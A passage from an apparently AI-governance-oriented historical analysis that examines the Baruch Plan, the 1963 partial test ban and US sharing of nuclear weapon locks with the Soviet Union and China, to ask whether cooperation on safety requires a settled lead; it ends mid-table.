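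The consultants left the order of the steps to negotiation, except that the Authority had to start by getting control of raw materials. The United States would disclose its secrets in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. It also stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls, but would not affect whether the controls worked.

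### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a documentary history written for a House committee, describes how senators repeatedly made Truman promise that no atomic secrets would leave the country before safeguards existed. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then deepened their distrust. Baruch also had to assure the Senate in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards.

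Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. In the speech that opened the negotiations on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for violators and said no country should be able to veto them. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could block such a decision. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. In today's terms, he feared a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance past the limits of an agreement. He thought the *response window*, the time other states would have to act before the advance became decisive, was too short for the Security Council's usual procedure. But punishing a great power would probably have meant war with or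 without a veto, so the change may have harmed goodwill more than it improved security.

Baruch also settled the order of the steps, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its full know-how only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

### Gromyko's proposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing bombs within three months. Committees would then work out how to share scientific information and enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. *Atomic Energy Control*,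 a New Zealand news report from that July archived by Papers Past, reports that Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

The disagreement was not mainly about technology. In the autumn the commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no reason to think effective control was technically impossible, although the Soviet member objected that the committee's information was incomplete and came largely from the United States.

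At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to get through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, by early 1947 the plan had no real chance of being adopted.

The Soviet position did change. In June 1947 Gromyko's delegation proposed an international inspectorate that would visit atomic plants periodically and make special inspections if it suspected a violation. In 1948 the Soviets offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time. But they still rejected international ownership and permanent inspectors, and American officials complained that the Soviet version of inspection was mostly bookkeeping. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948.

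### Who opens up first

Both governments reasonably feared going first. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Under Gromyko's original proposal, it would have given up that protection for a promise it could not check.

Under the American plan, the Authority would have started by surveying uranium, so foreign experts would have travelled through the Soviet Union while American factories kept making bombs. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the Soviet government considered Western ignorance of the country's true condition one of its greatest assets. The war had ruined much of the country, and Washington might have tried to exploit that weakness if it had known the extent. Washington would have kept what it learned even if the plan later broke down.

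Barnard and colleagues had written that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". This was a selling point in Washington, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

The timing made the offer worse for the Soviet Union. Barnard and colleagues said only that the transition would take "a period of years". If the two sides had signed in 1947 and the transition had taken five years, the United States would have remained the only country with bombs until 1952. By refusing and building its own bomb, the Soviet Union ended the monopoly in 1949.

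A monopoly is also hard to give up in stages. If the United States had destroyed half its bombs in return for half the access it wanted, it would still have been the only country with bombs, and the Soviet Union would have been much easier to target. The early steps could therefore do little for Soviet security, and Moscow had to trust Washington to take the last one. The size of the American lead made this commitment problem harder to solve.

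### Did either side negotiate in earnest?

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's archive, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, down to the wording of resolutions, but cautions that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and for that he needed a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan, not a treaty.

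The cables support this reading. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Molotov proposed adding permanent international control and inspection to the Soviet programme. He told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the programme for lacking these, and Stalin agreed to the proposal. Molotov presented the concession as an answer to criticism, though it may have been sincere. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

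There is also some evidence against the Americans, though it is weaker. The consultants plainly believed in their plan, and the government published it. But Baruch had called his proposal a basis for discussion, and it soon became a fairly firm position. When some of its American designers lost faith and suggested pulling out of the talks, allies dissuaded them. Wu cites the judgment that the talks went on "because world opinion would not let them stop". The United States kept adding to its arsenal throughout.

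If neither government would have signed anything, the episode is weak evidence of how either would have treated a better offer. But the race may have caused their insincerity. Each expected the other to keep or build the bomb, so neither had much reason to look for terms that would prevent it. Supporters of settling the lead first can reasonably cite this as an example of how an unsettled contest undermines negotiations.

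### How long the monopoly would last

American forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb differed widely. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime programme, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British lead over other countries to last three or four years at most. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, thought a Soviet bomb was much more likely to take 20 years, an estimate that Conant called "highly unsafe". All three later sat on Acheson's committee.

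| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1945 | A Soviet bomb in 3 to 4 years | 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves | 1945 | A Soviet bomb in 20 years | 1965 |
| Barnard and colleagues | March 1946 | The American position changes profoundly in 5 to 20 years | 1951 to 1966 |
| Baruch | June 1946 | Another country's bomb may take "several years" | None |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Bush and Conant's forecast had been almost exactly right, while Groves's was off by about 16 years. The test came before the earliest date in the consultants' range. Historians still disagree about how much spying helped, but the Soviet Union had capable physicists, and the Americans had already shown that a bomb would work.

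The negotiators seem to have listened to the optimists. Notes by one of Baruch's colleagues record Secretary of State James Byrnes saying that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy, and the working assumption was that they knew nothing. Wu infers that such estimates influenced American policy. A government that thinks it has 20 years has less reason to hurry than one that thinks it has three, so it can hold out for its preferred terms.

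Soviet leaders did not expect the monopoly to last. Molotov warned the UN in October 1946 that atomic bombs on one side might meet atomic bombs on the other, "and perhaps something else". In February 1947, Gromyko called a lasting monopoly an illusion and said that everyone seemed to agree, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947).

### Is a monopoly that will soon end a settled lead?

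Lead-first supporters can answer that the Baruch Plan never tested their view. A settled lead is one that both sides expect to last, and in 1946 the Soviet Union was working as fast as it could to end the American lead. One of Truman's stated principles was that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long. The United States was far ahead, but the contest was still open, and the lead-first view predicts that cooperation will fail in an open contest.

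The reply is sound, but supporters could easily abuse it. If they call a lead unsettled whenever talks fail and settled whenever they succeed, no evidence can count against them. They therefore have to judge a lead by what was visible before the outcome, such as official forecasts, leaders' statements and whether the weaker side was funding a programme to catch up. By that test, the 1946 lead was unsettled whatever happened at the UN. The test also makes it possible to refute the view. It would count against the view if rivals accepted binding limits while one of them was still racing to catch up, or if a leader refused to limit itself even after its rival had given up.

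This defense makes the lead-first advice harder to follow. The United States could hardly have been further ahead in 1946. If that lead was not enough to count as settled, a government must also persuade its rival to stop trying to catch up, and a bigger lead may make the rival try harder. Kugler and Zagare expected a challenger to yield to a preponderant state's demands, but the Soviet Union refused the American demands and sped up its own work.

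*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a different explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this account, the American lead itself was the obstacle in 1946, and moving closer to parity later helped.

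The case is also a problem for the mid-contest view, because an attempt at cooperation in an open contest failed. The insurance argument does explain why the United States made an offer, since Wu names the expected end of the monopoly as a major motive for seeking international control. But the same expectation gave the Soviet Union a reason to reject a treaty that kept it in second place and negotiate later, with a bomb of its own.

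The plan's terms may have been a bigger problem than its timing, however. Baruch asked a closed, war-damaged dictatorship to let foreigners run part of its industry, which went well beyond an ordinary limit on weapons. His failure is weak evidence about narrower agreements that leave each side in control of its own arsenal and factories, such as the partial test ban of 1963.

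## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

The talks that led to the partial test ban began in 1958, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was winning the arms race. In October 1957 it had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and the United States did not yet have a working missile with that range. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

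### The missile gap and the real numbers

The real gap was in America's favour. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. According to The American Prospect (1994), a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at a single test site. The United States had 185, along with more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, described the American advantage in a public speech that autumn.

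The Soviet Union had never been ahead in warheads either. The United States had about 7,300 warheads in 1958 and 28,100 in 1963, according to totals its government has since declassified. Outside researchers estimate that the Soviet Union had about 900 in 1958 and 4,200 in 1963. The American stockpile was therefore about eight times as large as the Soviet one when the talks began and nearly seven times as large when they ended.

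The lead in missiles, however, was unsettled until 1961, because many people in Washington thought the Soviets were pulling ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missiles.

American scientists were more confident about the warheads themselves. In March 1958 a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee wanted a test ban because it expected that lead to shrink without one. According to a declassified history of the committee, which ICAAD has put online, the advisers concluded in April that a ban would keep the United States technically superior for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained".

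### The Conference of Experts

The public wanted a ban for a different reason, which was concern about fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the end of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in six years, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified US records.

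On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and an American series was about to start, so Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick". He proposed that experts first study whether anyone could check a ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets thought a treaty would follow the study.

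The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Eight countries took part, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by the CIA's Scoville, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The American, British, French and Canadian scientists formed one team, while the Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations were formally separate. James Fisk led the American delegation, whose only diplomats were junior observers. The Soviets sent a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

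The experts soon agreed on how to detect most kinds of test. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and one in the sea produces sound that travels a long way through water. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, leaving only ground shaking, which can be hard to tell apart from that of the thousands of earthquakes that happen every year. The experts had data from one contained underground nuclear test, an American shot called Rainier, with a force of 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

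They accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The Western experts pointed out that a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they did not want to depend on stations staffed by a suspected country.

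The three main delegations proposed networks of very different sizes.

| Proposal | Control posts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Detect atmospheric tests by sound, and rely on existing earthquake stations for underground ones |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90 per cent of underground events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus 10 ships | Identify 90 per cent of underground events of 5 kilotons or more |

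The conference adopted a version of the British plan. Papers Past's *Geneva Report*, a press dispatch from that August, puts the posts 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify. The Soviets expected about 20 such events of 5 kilotons or more each year, and the Americans about 100. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

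This was still real joint technical work on a sensitive military subject, less than a year after Sputnik. The day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once formal negotiations began on 31 October. Khrushchev accepted the date, and all three nuclear powers rushed to carry out more tests before then.

### How new data undercut the agreement

Some of those last American tests, a series called Hardtack II, weakened the experts' conclusions. In January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

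Romney was badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the number in those two countries was about zero. He had sufficient data from only two explosions, and he had overestimated the number of small earthquakes. The Soviets challenged the American figures at the time, and some Air Force scientists doubted them too. But the National Security Archive reports that secrecy about the work delayed discovery of the error for several years.

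Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviets to see the change as a "breach of faith". Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, cutting the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Bethe, who favoured a ban, helped present the theory in Geneva and later recalled that it seemed to stun the Russians, because it implied that they would cheat on an enormous scale.

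In early 1960 the two sides nearly got round the problem by banning only underground tests large enough to identify. The United States proposed a limit at magnitude 4.75 on the seismic scale, and the Soviets accepted it in March, provided that everyone also paused smaller tests for a time. American experts converted magnitude *m* into explosive force *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula equivalent to

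*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*,

which makes 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* for the Nevada test site and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* for the main Soviet site, where the harder rock carried the signal better. The same limit would therefore have allowed explosions of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site.

Once the pause on smaller tests ended, the Soviet Union could have tested only about a quarter of what the United States could. Neither delegation seems to have realised this. Arguments about relative gains usually assume that governments can work out who benefits more from a deal, but in 1960 the science was not advanced enough for that.

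### The dispute over inspections

Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were due to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May 1960. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The three governments haggled over inspections for three more years.

| Period | American and British position | Soviet position |
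|---|---|---|
| Early 1959 | Inspect suspicious events according to technical criteria | A veto over each inspection |
| 1960 | About 20 a year | Three a year, with no veto |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 a year | Three a year |
| Late 1961 | International controls and inspections | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | Eight to ten a year, and privately as few as five | Two or three a year |

Better seismology partly explains why the American position moved. By 1962 a Pentagon research programme called Vela had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than the Americans had thought. Only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 were likely each year. In 1960 American officials had wanted to inspect a fifth of such events, which under the new estimate meant two or three inspections a year, the number the Soviets had offered. The United States had by then decided that the ban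 should cover smaller tests as well, so the old rule no longer quite applied, but the technical gap between the two sides had become small.

The political gap remained. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, which is close to what Khrushchev accused the Americans of wanting. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Stalin probably objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason, and a country with very few missiles has particular reason to hide where they are. The American lead therefore made inspection harder to negotiate, although it also made Washington more willing to compromise on the number of inspections.

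### The end of the moratorium

The three powers paused testing while they negotiated. This moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, although France, which was not part of the agreement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Its new test series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at more than 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT).

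Khrushchev explained himself to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 7 September. In the Soviet record of their talk, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1961), he complains that "we are behind Britain, America, and France on the number of tests". He said that the Western powers should accept parity in explosions and that stopping now would benefit "the imperialists". He also claimed that Soviet missiles were as far ahead of Western ones as a car is ahead of a horse cart.

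Khrushchev argued that a complete test ban would freeze an American advantage in warheads. He had an interest in justifying himself to a critic of testing, but the argument was sound. Eisenhower's science advisers had also thought in 1958 that a ban would preserve the American lead, which made it attractive to Washington and unattractive to Moscow.

The Soviet tests had plainly taken long preparation. A panel under Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. American laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable during that time, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing. When Kennedy ordered a test in reply, he wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet explosion, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The Soviet resumption was a breakout from an agreement with no verification, but not a decisive one, since the United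 States was testing again within two weeks.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what more testing would achieve. A White House memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1961) argued that it was "kidding ourselves" to expect a real jump on the Soviets if both sides tested. In December 1961, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall nuclear advantage, but warned that the Soviets could take it within two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons between the end of the moratorium and the end of 1962.

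### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. American spy planes found them in October, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After almost two weeks in which war seemed possible, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

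Richards and Zavales credit the Cuban missile crisis with persuading both governments to moderate their positions. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also dates the growth of trust between the two leaders from the crisis's peaceful end in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the Test Ban*. In December 1962 Khrushchev again accepted inspections in principle, and the Soviets offered to let foreigners help install sealed seismic recorders, or "black boxes", on Soviet territory.

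But the crisis did not produce a complete test ban. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but the American denied saying so. Talks in New York broke down in January 1963 over the number of inspections. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and he still refused a partial ban.

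The crisis had a clearer effect on communications. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph company whose messenger came by bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters because written messages left less room for misunderstanding than telephone calls through interpreters. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line opened at the end of August.

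Both governments had included better communications in their disarmament proposals before the Cuban missile crisis, but they agreed to the hotline only after it. The missile balance had hardly changed in those months, so the crisis explains the agreement much better than the balance does. However, the hotline is weak evidence against the view that safety cooperation must wait for a settled lead, because it was a tool for crisis communication.

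### The partial ban of 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a pause in underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators agreed on a text in ten days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

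The negotiators eliminated the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the ban. An atmospheric test sends sound, radio signals and radioactive debris across borders, so other countries can detect it. Seismic signals from an underground test cross borders too, but in 1963 they did not reliably distinguish a bomb from an earthquake, and someone might have had to visit the site. Seismologists solved much of this problem only after the treaty was signed. The treaty did ban underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It did not mention verification, because each side would rely on its own aircraft, satellites and listening stations.

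Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed similar limits in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time because underground testing would continue. A theory of why the two sides agreed in 1963 therefore has to explain why he then accepted nearly the same terms.

China was one likely reason for the treaty. It was about to become a nuclear power, and its alliance with Moscow was breaking down. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Lydia Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister's wife, told the American ambassador much the same at a party. The Soviets also feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, while Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. According to a CIA briefing that July, the Soviets also wanted calmer relations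 in Europe so that they could cut defence spending more easily. These motives would have existed regardless of which side was ahead in missiles.

### Who expected to gain

American officials nevertheless thought carefully about which side was ahead. In July 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, advised Kennedy that even a complete ban "is likely to be to the advantage of the United States", because the Americans led in making small weapons powerful for their weight. On 9 July 1963 Kennedy told his advisers that an atmospheric ban was to America's advantage too.

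The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were not convinced by the claim that a ban would preserve American technological superiority. In April 1963, they argued in *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (Office of the Historian, 1963) that the Soviets could cheat underground and already had "a substantial lead in very high-yield weapons". The CIA director, McCone, warned in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* (1963) that a ban would let the Soviets keep their lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons.

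The Americans led in small and medium warheads, and the Soviets led in very large ones. The treaty let the Americans keep improving theirs through underground tests. It also made the Soviet lead harder to challenge, because nobody could safely test very large warheads underground. Both sides therefore found the partial ban easier to accept than might be expected from missile counts alone.

The Joint Chiefs provide the best evidence for the lead-first view. The administration believed that their opposition would doom any treaty in the Senate. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* contains the conditions they drew up in July 1963 for supporting a partial ban. One was that the Soviet Union must not hold a militarily significant advantage in nuclear technology when the treaty took effect. They also demanded a vigorous underground test programme and readiness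 to resume atmospheric tests.

McNamara then used the American lead to persuade the Senate. Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*, a digest of news from the period, reports that he called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and said the treaty would maintain that superiority. The United States had more than 500 missiles and expected to have 1,700 by 1966. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. If senators had still believed in the missile gap, Kennedy would probably have struggled to get the two-thirds majority he needed.

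The American lead was therefore large and well known, and it helped with ratification. But it was not settled, because the Soviet Union did not expect to stay behind. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The Soviet government then built missiles fast enough to reach rough parity by the early 1970s. On the strict version of the lead-first view, the rivals should not have agreed to limit testing during such a buildup.

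Even the weaker condition of a large lead that both sides recognise does not explain why the test ban succeeded and the Baruch Plan failed, because the American monopoly of 1946 met that condition too. The two proposals differed more in what they demanded of the weaker side. The Baruch Plan would have had foreigners run Soviet atomic plants, while the 1963 treaty let no inspectors in and left Moscow free to catch up. When China accused the Soviet government of giving in to the Americans, Moscow replied that it could still test underground and enlarge its stockpile, as both superpowers then did for decades. The reply is quoted in the Senate debate reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

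## Sharing nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union and China

While the test ban negotiators were stuck on inspections, the United States shared a safeguard with the Soviet Union without negotiating over it. The safeguard was the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. American officials described it openly, partly so that the Soviets would hear about it. Twenty years later, Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with the same kind of lock, and the United States refused.

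The American lead over China was far more secure than the lead over the Soviet Union had been. If a settled lead makes a state more willing to share safeguards, China should have found it easier to get help than the Soviet Union did.

### What the locks are for

In the 1950s, troops who held an American nuclear weapon could often set it off without a code. Horace Wade, a general in Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, later said he used to worry about how many weapons his commander controlled. The United States also kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and Turkey, where allied troops might have seized them in a political crisis or the Soviet army might have captured them in a war. With a lock, troops can hold a weapon but need a code from the political leadership to set it off.

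In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked them because a lock might jam or the code might not arrive in time. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command avoided this problem by setting the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict Blair, because his claim was about how the codes were set. The US Navy did not fit its last locks until 1996 or 1997.

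An unauthorised launch is as deadly as an ordered one, and the country under attack may have to decide whether to retaliate before it knows whether the launch was authorised. A state therefore has a direct interest in whether its enemy's weapons have locks. If American weapons had locks and Soviet weapons did not, a Soviet colonel could still have started a war that neither government wanted.

But locks can also lead a country to take more risks with its weapons. Once American weapons in Europe had locks, the United States could spread them more widely without losing control of them. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials later hesitated to give Pakistan the technology because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted its control over them, raising the total risk.

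An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose the risk is the number of weapons at high readiness multiplied by the chance that each one goes off without orders. If a lock cuts that chance to a tenth and the owner triples the number of ready weapons, the risk falls by 70 per cent. If the lock only halves the chance, tripling the number of ready weapons raises the risk by 50 per cent.

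### Telling Moscow about the idea

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The speech was meant partly for a Soviet audience. American experts also explained the idea directly to their Soviet counterparts. According to some accounts, the United States offered the Soviet Union the technology itself in 1971, when the Soviets had nearly caught up in missiles.

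The early locks were simple, either three-number combination locks or electromechanical switches that opened with a four-digit code. A Soviet engineer who knew what such a lock was for could design one without seeing an American weapon or showing anyone a Soviet one.

The Soviet Union did build a similar system. When the country broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not use it, partly because Russia controlled the codes. It is much less clear how far the American disclosure contributed. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their officers' control, and Washington could not check whether Moscow acted on the suggestion.

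### Complexity and trust

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), an article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines American attempts to help other countries secure their nuclear weapons. According to Hatz's summary, whether such help succeeds depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

A state can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from the two countries to work together. The giver may then reveal how its own weapons work, and the receiver has to show its weapons, including their weak points, to the country most likely to exploit them. Neither will do this without a good deal of trust. In one of Ding's cases, American and Russian weapons scientists did cooperate closely after the Soviet collapse.

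The locks became more complex. Later models used codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also placed parts of these locks deep inside the warhead and connected them to its other safety devices, so helping another country install one means discussing how both countries' warheads are built.

The receiver also has to trust the lock. When the United States considered sharing the technology with Pakistan after 2001, Pakistani officials worried that it might contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to disable their weapons. American lawyers also objected. The United States instead spent about $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for the people who guarded Pakistan's arsenal.

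### China's requests

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account of the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He took part in much of what he describes, and he is also defending a programme he helped to create.

Chinese physicists began visiting Los Alamos in the 1970s. In 1982 its former director, Harold Agnew, became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, and he passed the request to the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories. Officials there refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

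The legal reason was debatable. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but China counted as a nuclear-weapon state under its definition because it had tested a bomb in 1964. American officials had also found a way to help France, an ally, with its locks in the early 1970s. French scientists described what they were doing, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

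Chinese officials asked again in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it believed answering would reveal too much about American warhead design, a difficulty Ding's explanation would predict.

China seemed to need the help. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had put reliability first and relied mostly on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked both *one-point safety* and the less sensitive explosives that make an accidental detonation unlikely. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation at a single point in its conventional explosive will not set off a significant nuclear explosion. Hecker and his colleagues also suggested that China might by then have had Russian help with locks.

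Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, that October. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on warhead safety and security, and he recommended this to Washington as one of four areas to start with. But the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

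Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese scientists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials equipment for protecting nuclear material. Hecker hoped such work would build enough trust to return to the safety of the weapons themselves.

### The Cox Report

A US House committee under Christopher Cox ended that hope with a classified report, finished in January 1999, which concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports the committee's view that China had exploited the relative openness of the American laboratories for decades and that its penetration of them "almost certainly continues today". In March the *New York Times* reported that investigators suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired the man, Wen Ho Lee, who later pleaded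 guilty to mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more moderate view. It found that China had obtained classified information through spying, including basic design information on the W88, a modern submarine missile warhead. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that contacts between the laboratories might improve nuclear safety. Hecker complains that Congress ignored this advice.

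China then cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories. In the mid-2000s its nuclear weapons officials were willing to resume contact if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the laboratories never restarted their programme.

Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016 a jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this field. NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

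### Did the size of the lead matter?

| Country | Period | American nuclear lead | Help with locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1962–63 | Large, but Moscow was working to close it | American experts described the idea |
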